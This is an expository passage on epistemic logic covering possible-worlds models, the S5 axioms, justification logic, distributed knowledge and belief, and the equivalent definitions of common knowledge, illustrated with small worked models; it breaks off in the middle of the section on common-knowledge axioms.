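# Distributed and Common Knowledge in Epistemic Logic, and How Justified Information Becomes Common Knowledge

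## How can knowledge, and the reasons for it, be written in logic?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows when somebody knows something, and what people know about each other's knowledge. The knowers are called agents because they need not be people; computer scientists apply the same formulas to robots and to processors in a network. Much of the subject concerns groups. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when its members could work it out by pooling what they each know. It has common knowledge of the fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact for which somebody has good evidence may start out as neither distributed nor common knowledge. To state exactly what has to happen before it becomes common knowledge, we need a way to write down both knowledge and evidence.

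The two notations have separate histories. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues credit the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright with the first formal analysis of knowledge, in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka with the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The notation for evidence grew out of the study of mathematical proof. Its first system was the Logic of Proofs, which the logician Sergei Artemov axiomatized in 1995, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011).

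### Possible worlds

As far as someone on a sunny street in San Francisco with no news from London can tell, it could be sunny or raining in London. In both cases, it is sunny in San Francisco. Logicians call each complete way things might be a possible world. In epistemic logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. So this person knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. New information rules out worlds, and the fewer worlds remain, the more the agent knows.

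A model of a situation (a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke) has three ingredients: a set of worlds, a list of which basic statements are true at each world, and for each agent i an accessibility relation R_i, which links each world to the worlds that i considers possible there. The formula K_i φ stands for "agent i knows φ", where φ can be any formula, including one about knowledge. Its truth condition is:

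K_i φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

We will use one small example throughout. Ann knows whether p is true. Bob knows whether p → q ("if p, then q") is true, where p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. There are four worlds, one for each way of assigning truth values to p and q. In world 10, for instance, p is true and q is false. The actual world is 11, where both are true.

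| World | p | q | p → q | Worlds Ann considers possible there | Worlds Bob considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | true | true | true | 11, 10 | 11, 01, 00 |
| 10 | true | false | false | 11, 10 | 10 |
| 01 | false | true | true | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 |
| 00 | false | false | true | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 |

At 11, Ann considers 11 and 10 possible. Since p is true at both, K_A p holds. Bob considers 11, 01 and 00 possible, and p → q is true at all three, so K_B(p → q) holds. Together, p and p → q entail q by modus ponens, but neither Ann nor Bob knows q, because Ann cannot exclude 10, Bob cannot exclude 00, and q is false at both.

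The model also determines what Ann and Bob know about each other. Ann knows that Bob knows whether p → q, because he does at every world. She does not know that Bob knows p → q to be true, since at 10 he knows it to be false. Likewise, Bob knows that Ann knows whether p is true, but he does not know which answer she has. The model therefore has to keep worlds that an agent has already excluded. At 11, Ann is certain that the world is not 00, but Bob considers 00 possible, so a description of what Ann thinks about Bob has to include it.

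In this example each agent's relation sorts the worlds into separate cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. Ann's cells are {11, 10} and {01, 00}, and Bob's are {11, 01, 00} and {10}. A relation sorts worlds this way whenever it links two worlds exactly when the agent has the same information in both. Such a relation is an equivalence relation: every world is linked to itself (reflexivity), links run both ways (symmetry), and two links in a row imply a direct one (transitivity). Economists and game theorists usually start with the cells and leave out the formulas. They treat a statement as an event, meaning the set of worlds where it is true, and say that agent i knows the event at world w if i's cell containing w lies wholly inside the event. Fagin and colleagues show that this approach agrees with the one that uses formulas. The event q is {11, 01}, and none of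 the four cells fits inside it, so neither Ann nor Bob knows q at any world in the model.

### The axioms of knowledge

Some formulas about knowledge are true in every example. Most of the discussion has been about four of them, whose names are mostly historical accidents.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | An agent who knows a conditional and its "if" part also knows its "then" part. | none |
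| T | K_i φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true. | reflexive |
| 4 | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | An agent who knows something knows that they know it. | transitive |
| 5 | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | An agent who does not know something knows that they do not. | Euclidean |

A relation is Euclidean if any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other. T holds if every world has a link to itself, because the actual world is then among those the agent considers possible, so a statement true in all of them is true in fact. Ann's situation at 11 illustrates 5. She does not know q, because she considers 10 possible, where q is false. At 10 she would consider the same two worlds possible and would not know q either. She therefore does not know q in any world she considers possible, which means she knows that she does not know it.

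To the axioms one adds the necessitation rule: if φ is a theorem, then K_i φ is a theorem as well. Ordinary propositional logic together with axiom K and this rule gives the weakest system, which is also called K. Adding axiom T gives the logic T. Adding 4 to that gives S4, and adding 5 to S4 gives S5. (In S5 the axiom 4 is redundant, since it follows from K, T and 5.) Fagin and colleagues prove that these lists are complete. The theorems of S5, for example, are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every model in which the accessibility relations are equivalence relations; for S4 the relations need only be reflexive and transitive. A short derivation shows the machinery at work:

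1. (p ∧ q) → p is a theorem of propositional logic.
2. K_i((p ∧ q) → p) follows by necessitation.
3. K_i(p ∧ q) → K_i p follows from line 2 and axiom K.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. It is easily confused with the formula φ → K_i φ, under which agents would know everything that is true. That formula fails in the example, where q is true at 11 but neither Ann nor Bob knows it.

Not everyone accepts all of these axioms. Hardly anyone disputes T, which separates knowledge from belief. Fagin and colleagues imagine a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does take them, the actual world is missing from those Fred considers possible, so reflexivity fails and what Fred would call knowledge is a false belief. Axiom 5 is much more contentious. Rasmus Rendsvig and John Symons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*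 (2019), reconstruct Hintikka's objection to it. A situation in which the agent has learned more is compatible with what the agent knows now, but the present situation is not compatible with what the agent knows in the later one, because the agent knows less now. On that understanding of "possible", links do not run both ways, so axiom 5 fails. S4 is then the closest fit to Hintikka's view. Timothy Williamson argues against even axiom 4, on the grounds that ordinary observation is inexact.

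Axiom K and necessitation cause a different problem, since they hold whatever relation is chosen. Together they imply that agents know every theorem and every logical consequence of what they know. Hintikka himself recognized that a person can know p and fail to see that q follows from it. The usual response to this problem of "logical omniscience" is to read K_i φ as "φ follows from i's information", whether or not i has done the reasoning. Fagin and colleagues adopt this reading and add that there is no single right notion of knowledge, only notions that suit particular applications. S5 is the natural choice for Ann and Bob because their relations are equivalence relations.

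### Mutual knowledge

The operators for individual agents are enough to define an operator E for "everyone knows". For a finite group, E φ abbreviates the conjunction of the formulas K_i φ, one for each member, and expresses mutual knowledge of φ. Repeating the operator gives E²φ, "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and in general E^k φ, which applies E k times.

Ann and Bob have very little mutual knowledge at 11. E φ holds there only if φ is true at the two worlds Ann considers possible and the three Bob considers possible, which together include all four worlds in the model. The statement that Ann knows whether p is true at all four, but neither p nor p → q is.

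A group can have mutual knowledge of a substantial fact even when its members don't know that the others know it. Suppose two children, a and b, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Let m be the statement that at least one of them is muddy. Each sees a muddy face, so both know m, and E m is true. But as far as a can tell, a's own forehead may be clean. If it were, b would see a clean face and would not know m. So a does not know that b knows m, and by the same reasoning b does not know that a knows it. Fagin and colleagues, who use this puzzle throughout their book, point out that adding a third muddy child makes E²m true, because any two of the three can see the mud on the remaining child, but E³m still fails.

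Agents can also differ in what they know about each other's knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rendsvig and Symons describe a model with three worlds, where p is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. Agent b cannot tell w1 from w2, and agent a cannot tell w2 from w3. At w1 both agents know p, and agent a knows that b knows it. But b does not know that a knows it, because b considers w2 possible, and at w2 agent a would not know p. w1 and w2 agree on p, the only basic statement in the model, and differ only in what agent a knows. Merging them would change what the agents know, so a world in such a model is more than a list of basic facts.

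### Justification terms

Knowledge has traditionally been defined as justified true belief. The modal approach represents belief with possible worlds and truth with axiom T, but it has nothing that represents justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justification logic sets the definition beside its opening example, in which someone says that Abraham Lincoln was tall and is asked "How do you know?" They will mention a book, or photographs of Lincoln standing next to other people, rather than reply that he was tall in all worlds compatible with their information.

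Justification logic adds a second kind of expression, the justification term. If t is a term and φ a formula, then t:φ is a formula, read as "t is a justification for φ". The logician Giordani describes this as replacing "φ is known" with "φ is known in virtue of justifier t". K_i φ means that agent i knows φ, while t:φ gives the reason φ should be accepted. The two also differ in logical form. K_i φ is a claim about all the worlds the agent considers possible, whereas supporting a claim with evidence requires producing a single item, the term t.

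Terms have structure. Variables x, y, z stand for unspecified evidence, constants a, b, c for evidence that the logic does not analyse further, and operations build larger terms out of smaller ones. The Logic of Proofs has these principles:

| Principle | Formula | Result of putting K_i for every term |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → [s·t]:ψ) | axiom K |
| Sum | s:φ → [s+t]:φ and t:φ → [s+t]:φ | K_i φ → K_i φ, a triviality |
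| Factivity | t:φ → φ | axiom T |
| Checker | t:φ → !t:(t:φ) | axiom 4 |

Application is the central principle. If s justifies a conditional and t justifies its "if" part, the compound term s·t justifies its "then" part, and the term shows which pieces of evidence were used and in what order. Sum combines two bodies of evidence, and the combination justifies whatever either one justifies. By factivity, only true statements have justifications. This is right for proofs and for knowledge, but logicians drop it to describe evidence that can mislead. If t justifies φ, the checker, written with an exclamation mark, produces a further justification, !t, for the claim that t justifies φ, much as a referee verifies a proof.

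These principles only produce new justifications from old ones. Without initial justifications, the system proves no formula of the form t:φ, not even for a logical axiom. We therefore use constants to justify axioms, assuming c:A for an axiom A and some constant c. Artemov (2017), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, calls the chosen set of these formulas a constant specification and distinguishes several kinds. It can be empty, for an agent who takes nothing for granted, or it can supply a constant for every axiom. In the second case, constants and application together replace the necessitation rule. For example, if we assume c:((p ∧ q) → p) for the earlier theorem, application gives x:(p ∧ q) → [c·x]:p. The modal version has the same K_i on both sides, but here the term changes from x to c·x, which records the added step of reasoning.

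The extra detail helps with a philosophical puzzle called the Red Barn example. A driver sees a real barn in a district that, unknown to the driver, is full of papier-mâché ones. Most people would deny that the driver knows it is a barn. But if the barn is red and the district has no red fakes, the driver does know that it is a red barn, which implies that it is a barn. With a single modal operator, it seems we must say that the driver knows the stronger statement but not the weaker one, which violates axiom K. Justification terms remove the conflict. Let u be the driver's impression of a barn, v the impression of a red barn, and a the justification for the logical truth that red barns are barns. Application gives [a·v] as a justification for "it is a barn" that amounts to knowledge. The impression u is another justification for the same statement, but it gives only belief.

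A true statement can have both a good justification and a bad one. Artemov gives the example of 16/64 = 1/4. One pupil might get this by dividing top and bottom by 16, which is valid, and another by striking out the two sixes, which is not. An operator that records only the accepted result does not distinguish between the two pupils.

Terms also allow finer distinctions than worlds do. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable, so both are true at every possible world, and an agent who knows one in the sense of K_i knows the other. But a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Accordingly, in justification logic one cannot infer t:ψ from t:φ and the equivalence of φ and ψ. Given a justification u for the equivalence, however, one can build from t and u a longer term that justifies ψ.

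Suppose that t is Ann's evidence for p and s is Bob's evidence for p → q. Application then gives [s·t]:q, so the term s·t justifies q, which neither of them knows. The formula doesn't show whose evidence s·t is, and we can't tell who knows q because of it without a further axiom connecting terms with the operators K_i. The axiom of this kind that grants the most knowledge is t:φ → K_i φ for every agent i, which means that every agent knows whatever t justifies. It suits evidence that is available to everyone, but Ann's and Bob's evidence is still private.

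## What does a group know when its members pool what each one knows?

Ann knows p and Bob knows p → q, so someone who learned everything the two of them know could conclude q. This makes q distributed knowledge in their group. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses imagined a "wise man" to whom all the members report, as van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer recount in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)* (1997). The wise man excludes a world as soon as any one member can exclude it. The standard definition turns this picture into a truth condition. For a group G:

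D_G φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v for every i in G.

The group's accessibility relation is therefore the intersection of its members' relations. When the group is clear from context, we can write D φ.

| World | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible | Worlds in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | 11, 10 | 11, 01, 00 | 11 |
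| 10 | 11, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 | 01, 00 |
| 00 | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 | 01, 00 |

At 11, Bob excludes 10 and Ann excludes 01 and 00, which leaves only 11. D φ therefore holds for every formula φ that is true at 11, including q. Pooling achieves less at the other worlds. At 10, Bob knows that p → q is false, so he already knows that p is true and q is false, and Ann has nothing to add. At 01, Ann knows that p is false, which implies p → q, so Bob has nothing to add, and q is not distributed knowledge even though it is true.

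### The axioms of distributed knowledge

An intersection of equivalence relations is itself an equivalence relation, so D obeys the same S5 axioms as the knowledge of a single agent. Two more axioms connect groups with their members and with larger groups. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, give this list:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K for D | D_G(φ → ψ) → (D_G φ → D_G ψ) | Distributed knowledge is closed under modus ponens. |
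| T for D | D_G φ → φ | Whatever is distributed knowledge is true. |
| 5 for D | ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ | If φ is not distributed knowledge, that fact is. |
| Single member | K_i φ ↔ D_{i} φ | In a group of one, distributed knowledge is the member's own knowledge. |
| Monotonicity | D_G φ → D_H φ, if G is part of H | Whatever a subgroup has, the larger group has. |

Monotonicity holds because each new member can only remove worlds from the intersection. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) has an example with three agents, any two of whom have distributed knowledge of p. By monotonicity, all three together have it as well.

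With these axioms we can derive D q for Ann and Bob without looking at any worlds:

1. K_A p → D p follows from the single-member axiom and monotonicity.
2. K_B(p → q) → D(p → q) follows in the same way.
3. D(p → q) → (D p → D q) is axiom K for D.
4. (K_A p ∧ K_B(p → q)) → D q follows from lines 1 to 3.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that a general rule can replace the principle K_i φ → D φ, which lines 1 and 2 use. Under this rule, if (ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₘ) → φ is a theorem, then so is (K₁ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ Kₘψₘ) → D φ. So if each member knows one formula and these formulas together imply φ, the group has distributed knowledge of φ. Unlike the term s·t, the formula D q does not show whose information supports q.

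The axioms in the table, added to S5 for the individual agents, are complete for models in which the agents' relations are equivalence relations and the relation for D is the intersection of those relations, so they prove every formula valid in all such models. This is a little surprising, because the axioms do not force the relation for D to be the intersection. K_i φ → D φ requires only that the relation for D be contained in each agent's relation, so it could be smaller than the intersection. As van der Hoek and colleagues note, no modal formula expresses that the relation for D equals the intersection.

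Pooling also does not change which formulas are theorems. If D φ is a theorem, then so is φ, by axiom T, and so is K_i φ for every agent i, by necessitation. A group can know more than its members only when those members have information about a particular situation, as Ann and Bob do.

### Two common descriptions that are not quite right

People often describe distributed knowledge as everything the members know, put together. Ågotnes and Wáng begin with "the sum of the knowledge in a group" before giving the exact version. If "sum" means the union of what the members know, it leaves out q, because Ann knows p, Bob knows p → q, and neither knows q. The operator for this union is K_A φ ∨ K_B φ, "Ann knows φ or Bob knows φ". It holds for p and for p → q but not for q, so it violates axiom K. For this reason, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) rejects it as too weak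 to define D. We pool the members' information by taking the intersection of the sets of worlds they consider possible, which shrinks the set of worlds and enlarges the set of known formulas.

A group can have distributed knowledge of a statement that one of its members could never come to know. Distributed knowledge is also often described as what the members could come to know by talking to each other, which Ågotnes and Wáng call a misconception. In our example, q is true at 11 and Ann does not know it, so q ∧ ¬K_A q is true there. Since 11 is the only world in the intersection, D(q ∧ ¬K_A q) is also true. But Ann can never know q ∧ ¬K_A q, however long she talks to Bob, because she would have to know q, and then the second half would be false. The operator D concerns the situation before anybody communicates. By combining their information, Ann and Bob could discover that q was true and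 that Ann did not know it. Expressing what they know afterwards requires a separate operator.

### When the members cannot put their knowledge into words

The natural way to repair the union is to add its logical consequences. On this reading, a group has distributed knowledge of φ when φ follows from all the formulas its members know, taken together. Van der Hoek and colleagues use the term "principle of full communication" for the claim that whenever D φ holds, φ follows from those formulas. The principle holds for Ann and Bob but not for every group.

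Suppose Carol has seen how a coin landed. Dan hasn't, but he knows whether a lamp "matches" the coin, which it does if the lamp is on and the coin shows heads, or if the lamp is off and the coin shows tails. The language has a single basic statement, p, for "the lamp is on", and no way to refer to the coin.

| World | Coin | Lamp | p | Worlds Carol considers possible | Worlds Dan considers possible |
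|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | heads | on | true | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | heads | off | false | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | tails | on | true | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | tails | off | false | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |

At world 1, the only world that both consider possible is 1 itself. The lamp is on there, so D p is true.

What Carol and Dan can say depends on which sets of worlds a formula can pick out. The formula p picks out {1, 3} and ¬p picks out {2, 4}. Combining these with "and" and "or" adds only the empty set and the set of all four worlds. The knowledge operators add no further sets, because each agent always considers two worlds possible, one where the lamp is on and one where it is off. So neither agent can know p or know ¬p, and K_i φ is true at all four worlds if φ is, and at none otherwise.

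Carol and Dan therefore know exactly the same formulas, those true at all four worlds. All of these are true at world 2, where the lamp is off, so p is not a logical consequence of everything the two of them know, even though D p is true. Adding the operator D to their language would not change this. Every intersection in this model contains just one world, so D φ is equivalent to φ and defines no new sets of worlds.

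The gap disappears if we add an atomic formula r to the language, meaning "the coin shows heads", and leave everyone's information unchanged. At world 1, Carol then knows r and Dan knows p ↔ r, and these two formulas together imply p.

The model that van der Hoek and colleagues used to refute the principle has six worlds. Mark Ryan pointed out to them that the argument needs only four. They kept the other two so as not to suggest that it depends on D φ being equivalent to φ, as it is in the lamp model. They also proved that the gap never arises in a model that meets two conditions:

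- The model is finite.
- It is distinguishing, which means that for any two worlds some formula is true at one and false at the other.

In such a model, we can write a formula that is true only at one chosen world by using "and" to join the formulas that separate it from each of the others. Joining several of these with "or" gives a formula that is true at exactly the worlds in any set we choose. So for each agent there is a formula that is true at exactly the worlds they consider possible, and the agent knows it. Everyone also knows that if all the agents' formulas are true, then φ is true, because this conditional is true at every world in the model. Together, the agents' formulas and the conditional imply φ. The model of Ann and Bob meets both conditions. The lamp model is finite, but no formula separates 1 from 3 or 2 from 4.

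Being distinguishing is not enough in an infinite model. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) gives an example with two agents, a and b, and two infinite lists of statements, p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …. Agent a knows which p statements are true, and b knows which q statements are true. Both know that a further statement, r, is true exactly when the two lists agree at every position. Suppose every statement on both lists is false, so r is true. The intersection contains only the actual world, so D r holds. But any formula mentions only finitely many statements, so after a and b each state one formula, however long, the lists might still disagree at a later position.

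The intersection remains the standard definition of distributed knowledge. It suits questions about how much information a group has, but it can give the wrong answer to questions about what the members could tell each other. Van der Hoek and colleagues question whether group knowledge is of any use if the members cannot turn it into knowledge that one of them has. Galimullin and Kuijer explain the appeal of the intersection by noting that people can also share information by pointing at things, and machines by merging their databases. The lamp model suggests that, in finite models, the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since we can always add enough basic statements to tell the worlds apart. In infinite models it is also about the length of messages, and a larger vocabulary does not resolve that.

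The intersection can also make a group implausibly well informed. Van der Hoek and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript by Alessio Lomuscio and Mark Ryan on "interpreted systems", which computer scientists use to model networks of processors. In these systems D φ is equivalent to φ, as in the lamp model, so the processors together would know every fact. Van der Hoek and colleagues suggest this may be too optimistic.

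### Notions between sentences and worlds

Galimullin and Kuijer show that there is more than one notion between the two readings. Their definitions differ in whether the members share formulas or exclude worlds directly, whether each member can share one formula or infinitely many, whether they speak at once or in turn, and whether everyone has to learn φ or only one member. The sensible combinations give twelve definitions. They show that many of these are equivalent, which leaves five different notions. The table lists them from the most demanding to the least, so a group that has distributed knowledge of φ in one row also has it in every row below.

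| How the members share | Who has to learn φ | Example that satisfies this notion but not the one above |
|---|---|---|
| One formula each | one member or all, with the same result | – |
| A possibly infinite set of formulas each | all members | r is true exactly when two infinite lists agree |
| A possibly infinite set of formulas each | one member | only b knows how r depends on the lists |
| In turn, continuing even after infinitely many turns | one member or all, with the same result | b and c can contribute only after a finishes an infinite list |
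| By excluding worlds directly (the intersection) | one member or all, with the same result | Carol, Dan and the lamp |

The top row is equivalent to the reading on which φ follows from everything the members know, even though they know infinitely many formulas and share only one each. Epistemic logic is compact, so whatever follows from an infinite set of formulas follows from some finite part of it, and each member can join a finite number of formulas into one. The order of speaking does not matter, because an agent who would have waited for the others can instead say what follows if their statements are true. For example, if Bob would have replied q after Ann said p, he can say p → q when they have to speak at the same moment.

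This trick stops working when the condition is infinitely long. In the example for the third row, whether r is true depends on how many positions the two lists differ in. Agent b knows that r is true if this number is even. Agent a does not know whether r requires an even or an odd number. If a shares the whole p list, b can work out that r is true. But b cannot explain the rule to a, because no formula expresses it. Nor can b announce r, because they speak simultaneously and b does not know r yet. If b had another turn after the infinite list, b could announce r, which is why it no longer matters in the fourth row whether one member or all of them have to learn φ.

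Galimullin and Kuijer do not let the members share formulas that contain D. If the members could share them, φ might be distributed knowledge only if the members could tell each other that it was. Galimullin and Kuijer construct a model in which the definition would then allow both D p and ¬D p. They also note that logicians have found axioms only for the intersection, which is a practical reason to keep using it.

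In *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, Dong (2024) studies cases where pooling does harm. In one example, a company sells access to two servers. One links users to ID numbers, and the other links ID numbers to the websites visited. A customer with access to both could find out which websites a particular user visits, so the European privacy law GDPR forbids selling both together. To describe what the customer would learn, Dong defines what agent b knows given the knowledge of agent a as the formulas true at every world where b's information and everything a knows are both true. Given Bob's knowledge, Ann knows q at 11, because p → q is false at 10, which leaves only 11. Given Dan's knowledge, Carol still does not know whether the lamp is on, because Dan knows no formula that would tell her. This notion therefore lies between individual and distributed knowledge.

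The definition is flawed because the formulas that a knows may themselves be about pooled knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer avoid this kind of circularity. Dong also states a completeness theorem, but one of the axioms requires a single formula ψ such that one agent knows ψ and the other knows ψ → φ. Such a formula always exists in a finite model, but none exists when φ is r in the model with two infinite lists, so the theorem cannot hold for all models.

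*Synergistic Knowledge* (2024) goes beyond the intersection by allowing agents who act together as a unit to tell apart worlds that none of them can tell apart alone. The ordinary intersection is the special case in which every agent acts separately.

### When the members have beliefs instead of knowledge

Pooling knowledge never leads to a contradiction, because every agent considers the actual world possible and so the actual world is always in the intersection. Beliefs can be false, so pooling them can lead to a contradiction.

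A group has distributed belief in φ if φ is true at every world that all its members consider possible. Suppose Carol believes that the lamp is on and Dan believes that it is off. Each has consistent beliefs, but there is no world that both consider possible, so the condition holds trivially and the group has distributed belief in every φ, including p ∧ ¬p. Checking the members in pairs does not always reveal such a conflict. If one agent believes p, another p → q and a third ¬q, the beliefs of any two are consistent, but those of all three are not.

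One response is to combine beliefs without drawing every consequence. *Pointwise intersection in neighbourhood modal logic* (Van De Putte and Klein, 2018) represents an agent's beliefs as a collection of sets of worlds, one for each belief. A group belief is the intersection of one set from each member. In the paper's weakest logic, Carol and Dan's group still believes a contradiction, because their two sets have no world in common. But the contradiction does not commit the group to any other belief, because the group can believe a statement without believing everything it implies. The drawback is that the group may fail to believe even obvious consequences of its beliefs.

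Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, keep the consequences and measure how strong the conflict is. Each agent has a list of sentences, each with a number for how strongly the agent believes it. Pooling the lists adds up the members' numbers for each sentence. A world's implausibility is the total strength of the group's sentences that are false there. The group believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true at every world whose implausibility is at most k. When k is 0, these are the worlds where every sentence on the pooled list is true, as in ordinary distributed belief.

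Their example is a committee of four people who have to decide whether to fund a research project. All of them believe that a project deserves funding exactly when its idea is innovative and its team is strong. One member believes that the idea is innovative and another that it is not; a third believes that the team is strong and the fourth that it is not. To see how the method works, let these beliefs have strengths 3, 1, 2 and 4 in that order, and let each member believe the funding criterion with strength 5. The four worlds that satisfy the criterion are:

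| Idea innovative? | Team strong? | Deserves funding? | Beliefs that are false there | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | idea not innovative (1), team not strong (4) | 5 |
| yes | no | no | idea not innovative (1), team strong (2) | 3 |
| no | yes | no | idea innovative (3), team not strong (4) | 7 |
| no | no | no | idea innovative (3), team strong (2) | 5 |

We can ignore worlds that violate the criterion, because their implausibility is at least 20. No world has an implausibility below 3, so the committee believes everything at strengths 0, 1 and 2, and Lorini and Rozplokhas would say that its members disagree with strength 3. At strengths 3 and 4, the committee considers exactly one world possible, in which the idea is innovative but the team is weak. It therefore believes that the project does not deserve funding and no longer believes the opposite. At strength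 5, it also considers the world where the project deserves funding possible, so it has no belief either way.

This gives a usable answer when the plain intersection gives none, and Lorini and Rozplokhas provide a complete set of axioms for it. But adding the numbers assumes that the members are equally reliable and that their information is independent. If two members of the committee have heard the same rumour about the team, the rumour counts twice.

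## What is common knowledge, and are its definitions equivalent?

Common knowledge is at the opposite extreme from distributed knowledge because it requires every level of mutual knowledge (E φ, E²φ, E³φ and so on). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows, so this is only mutual knowledge. Once one student announces to the class that the instructor will be late, each knows that the others know, each knows that they all know that, and so on indefinitely.

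According to the encyclopedia, Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, and David Lewis introduced the term and gave the first full philosophical account in *Convention* (1969). Stephen Schiffer (1972) and Robert Aumann (1976) independently gave their own definitions. In computer science, Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) used common knowledge to study what networks of processors can do together.

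### Four definitions

The literature contains four main ways of defining common knowledge in a possible-worlds model.

| Definition | φ is common knowledge at world w if and only if |
|---|---|
| Iterated knowledge | E^k φ is true at w for every k = 1, 2, 3, … |
| Reachability | φ is true at every world reachable from w |
| Greatest fixed point | w is in the largest set X that satisfies X ↔ E(φ ∧ X) |
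| Aumann's events | w is in some event F that lies inside φ and that everyone knows whenever it occurs |

A world is reachable from w if a finite chain of one or more links leads from w to it, where each link belongs to the accessibility relation of some group member. We will use the reachability definition of C φ because it is the easiest to check.

From 11, Ann and Bob can reach any of the four worlds in one link, so C φ is true at 11 only if φ is true at all four. Since q is false at 10 and 00, it is not common knowledge at 11, even though it is distributed knowledge there. Neither p nor p → q is common knowledge either. Ann and Bob do have common knowledge of how the information is divided between them, because at every world Ann knows whether p is true and Bob knows whether p → q is true.

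The fixed-point definition looks circular by design. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's evening gown and says it was his fault. The waiter and guest are now in a setting where both have heard the admission and know that they are in this setting. Gilbert Harman proposed in 1977 to define common knowledge by this circularity, and Jon Barwise later made the proposal precise. In the equation, X is the proposition that the waiter and guest are in such a setting. The definition takes the largest solution because the equation can have others, including the impossible proposition if knowledge implies truth.

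Aumann worked with events and cells. An event that everyone knows whenever it occurs is sometimes called a common truism. We find the smallest one containing a given world by merging overlapping cells, whoever they belong to, until no two overlap. Bob's cell {11, 01, 00} overlaps both of Ann's, so all four worlds merge into a single cell, which gives the same answer as before. Economists call the resulting partition the meet. Distributed knowledge corresponds to the opposite operation, the join, which divides the worlds into the smaller cells {11}, {10} and {01, 00}.

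### Why the definitions agree

In possible-worlds models with equivalence relations, all four definitions pick out the same worlds. The proof takes three steps.

1. *Iterated knowledge and reachability.* E φ is true at w when φ is true at every world one link away. By induction on k, E^k φ is true at w when φ is true at the end of every chain of k links. Each reachable world is at the end of a chain of some finite length, so E^k φ holds for every k exactly when φ is true at every reachable world.
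2. *Reachability and the greatest fixed point.* Let X be the set of worlds where C φ is true. Anything reachable from w is either one link away or reachable from a world that is. So w is in X exactly when every world one link away is in X and makes φ true, which is the equation. Now take any solution Y and start from a world in Y. Every world one link away makes φ true and is again in Y, so the same holds two links away, and so on. Therefore φ is true at every reachable world, and Y lies inside X.
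3. *Reachability and Aumann's events.* If everyone knows F whenever it occurs, no link leads out of F. So if w is in F and F lies inside φ, then φ is true at every world reachable from w. Conversely, if φ is true at all those worlds, let F be the set of them. No link leads out of this set, and it contains w because every world has a link to itself.

Steps 1 and 2 work for any accessibility relations, as Fagin and colleagues point out for their own versions of these arguments. Step 3 needs reflexivity to ensure that w is in F.

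### The axioms and the induction rule

We can reason about common knowledge without drawing models by adding one axiom and one rule to the logic of individual knowledge. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2026) cites Daniel Lehmann's 1984 paper on knowledge puzzles as an early source for such axioms.

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point axiom | C φ → E(φ ∧ C φ) |
| Induction rule | from φ → E(φ ∧ ψ), infer φ → C ψ |

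We can use the fixed-point axiom to derive consequences from common knowledge. Applying it k times gives C φ → E^k φ. But we can't use it to prove that anything is common knowledge. The axiom would still hold if we interpreted C φ as always false, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

The induction rule gives the other direction. Suppose that whenever φ is true, everyone knows both φ and ψ. Since everyone knows φ, and φ guarantees that everyone knows ψ, everyone knows that everyone knows ψ. They also know that everyone knows φ, so we can repeat the argument to get φ → E^k ψ for every k. Without the rule, we could prove each of these formulas but could not derive φ → C ψ from them, because there are infinitely many. When ψ is φ, the rule becomes "from φ → E φ, infer φ → C φ", which is Aumann's condition on events written as a formula.

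Here is the rule at work:

1. C φ → E(φ ∧ C φ) is the fixed-point axiom.
2. C φ → E(C φ ∧ C φ) follows, because anyone who knows φ ∧ C φ knows C φ.
3. C φ → C C φ follows by the induction rule, with C φ in place of both φ and ψ.

Common knowledge satisfies axiom 4 even if the individual agents' knowledge does not, because joining two chains of worlds end to end makes another chain. Halpern and Moses add that if each agent's knowledge satisfies S5, then so does common knowledge, because reachability is then an equivalence relation too.

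As with necessitation, the premise of the induction rule has to be a theorem (or at least true throughout the model). World 10 in the example shows why. There p is true, and both Ann and Bob know it, so p → E p is true at 10. But Ann considers 11 possible, where Bob does not know p, and at 11 Bob considers worlds possible where p is false. Hence p is not common knowledge at 10. The trouble is that p → E p is true there without being common knowledge itself. Herzig and Perrotin, in *On the Axiomatisation of Common Knowledge* (2020), set the rule beside an axiom that builds in this condition:

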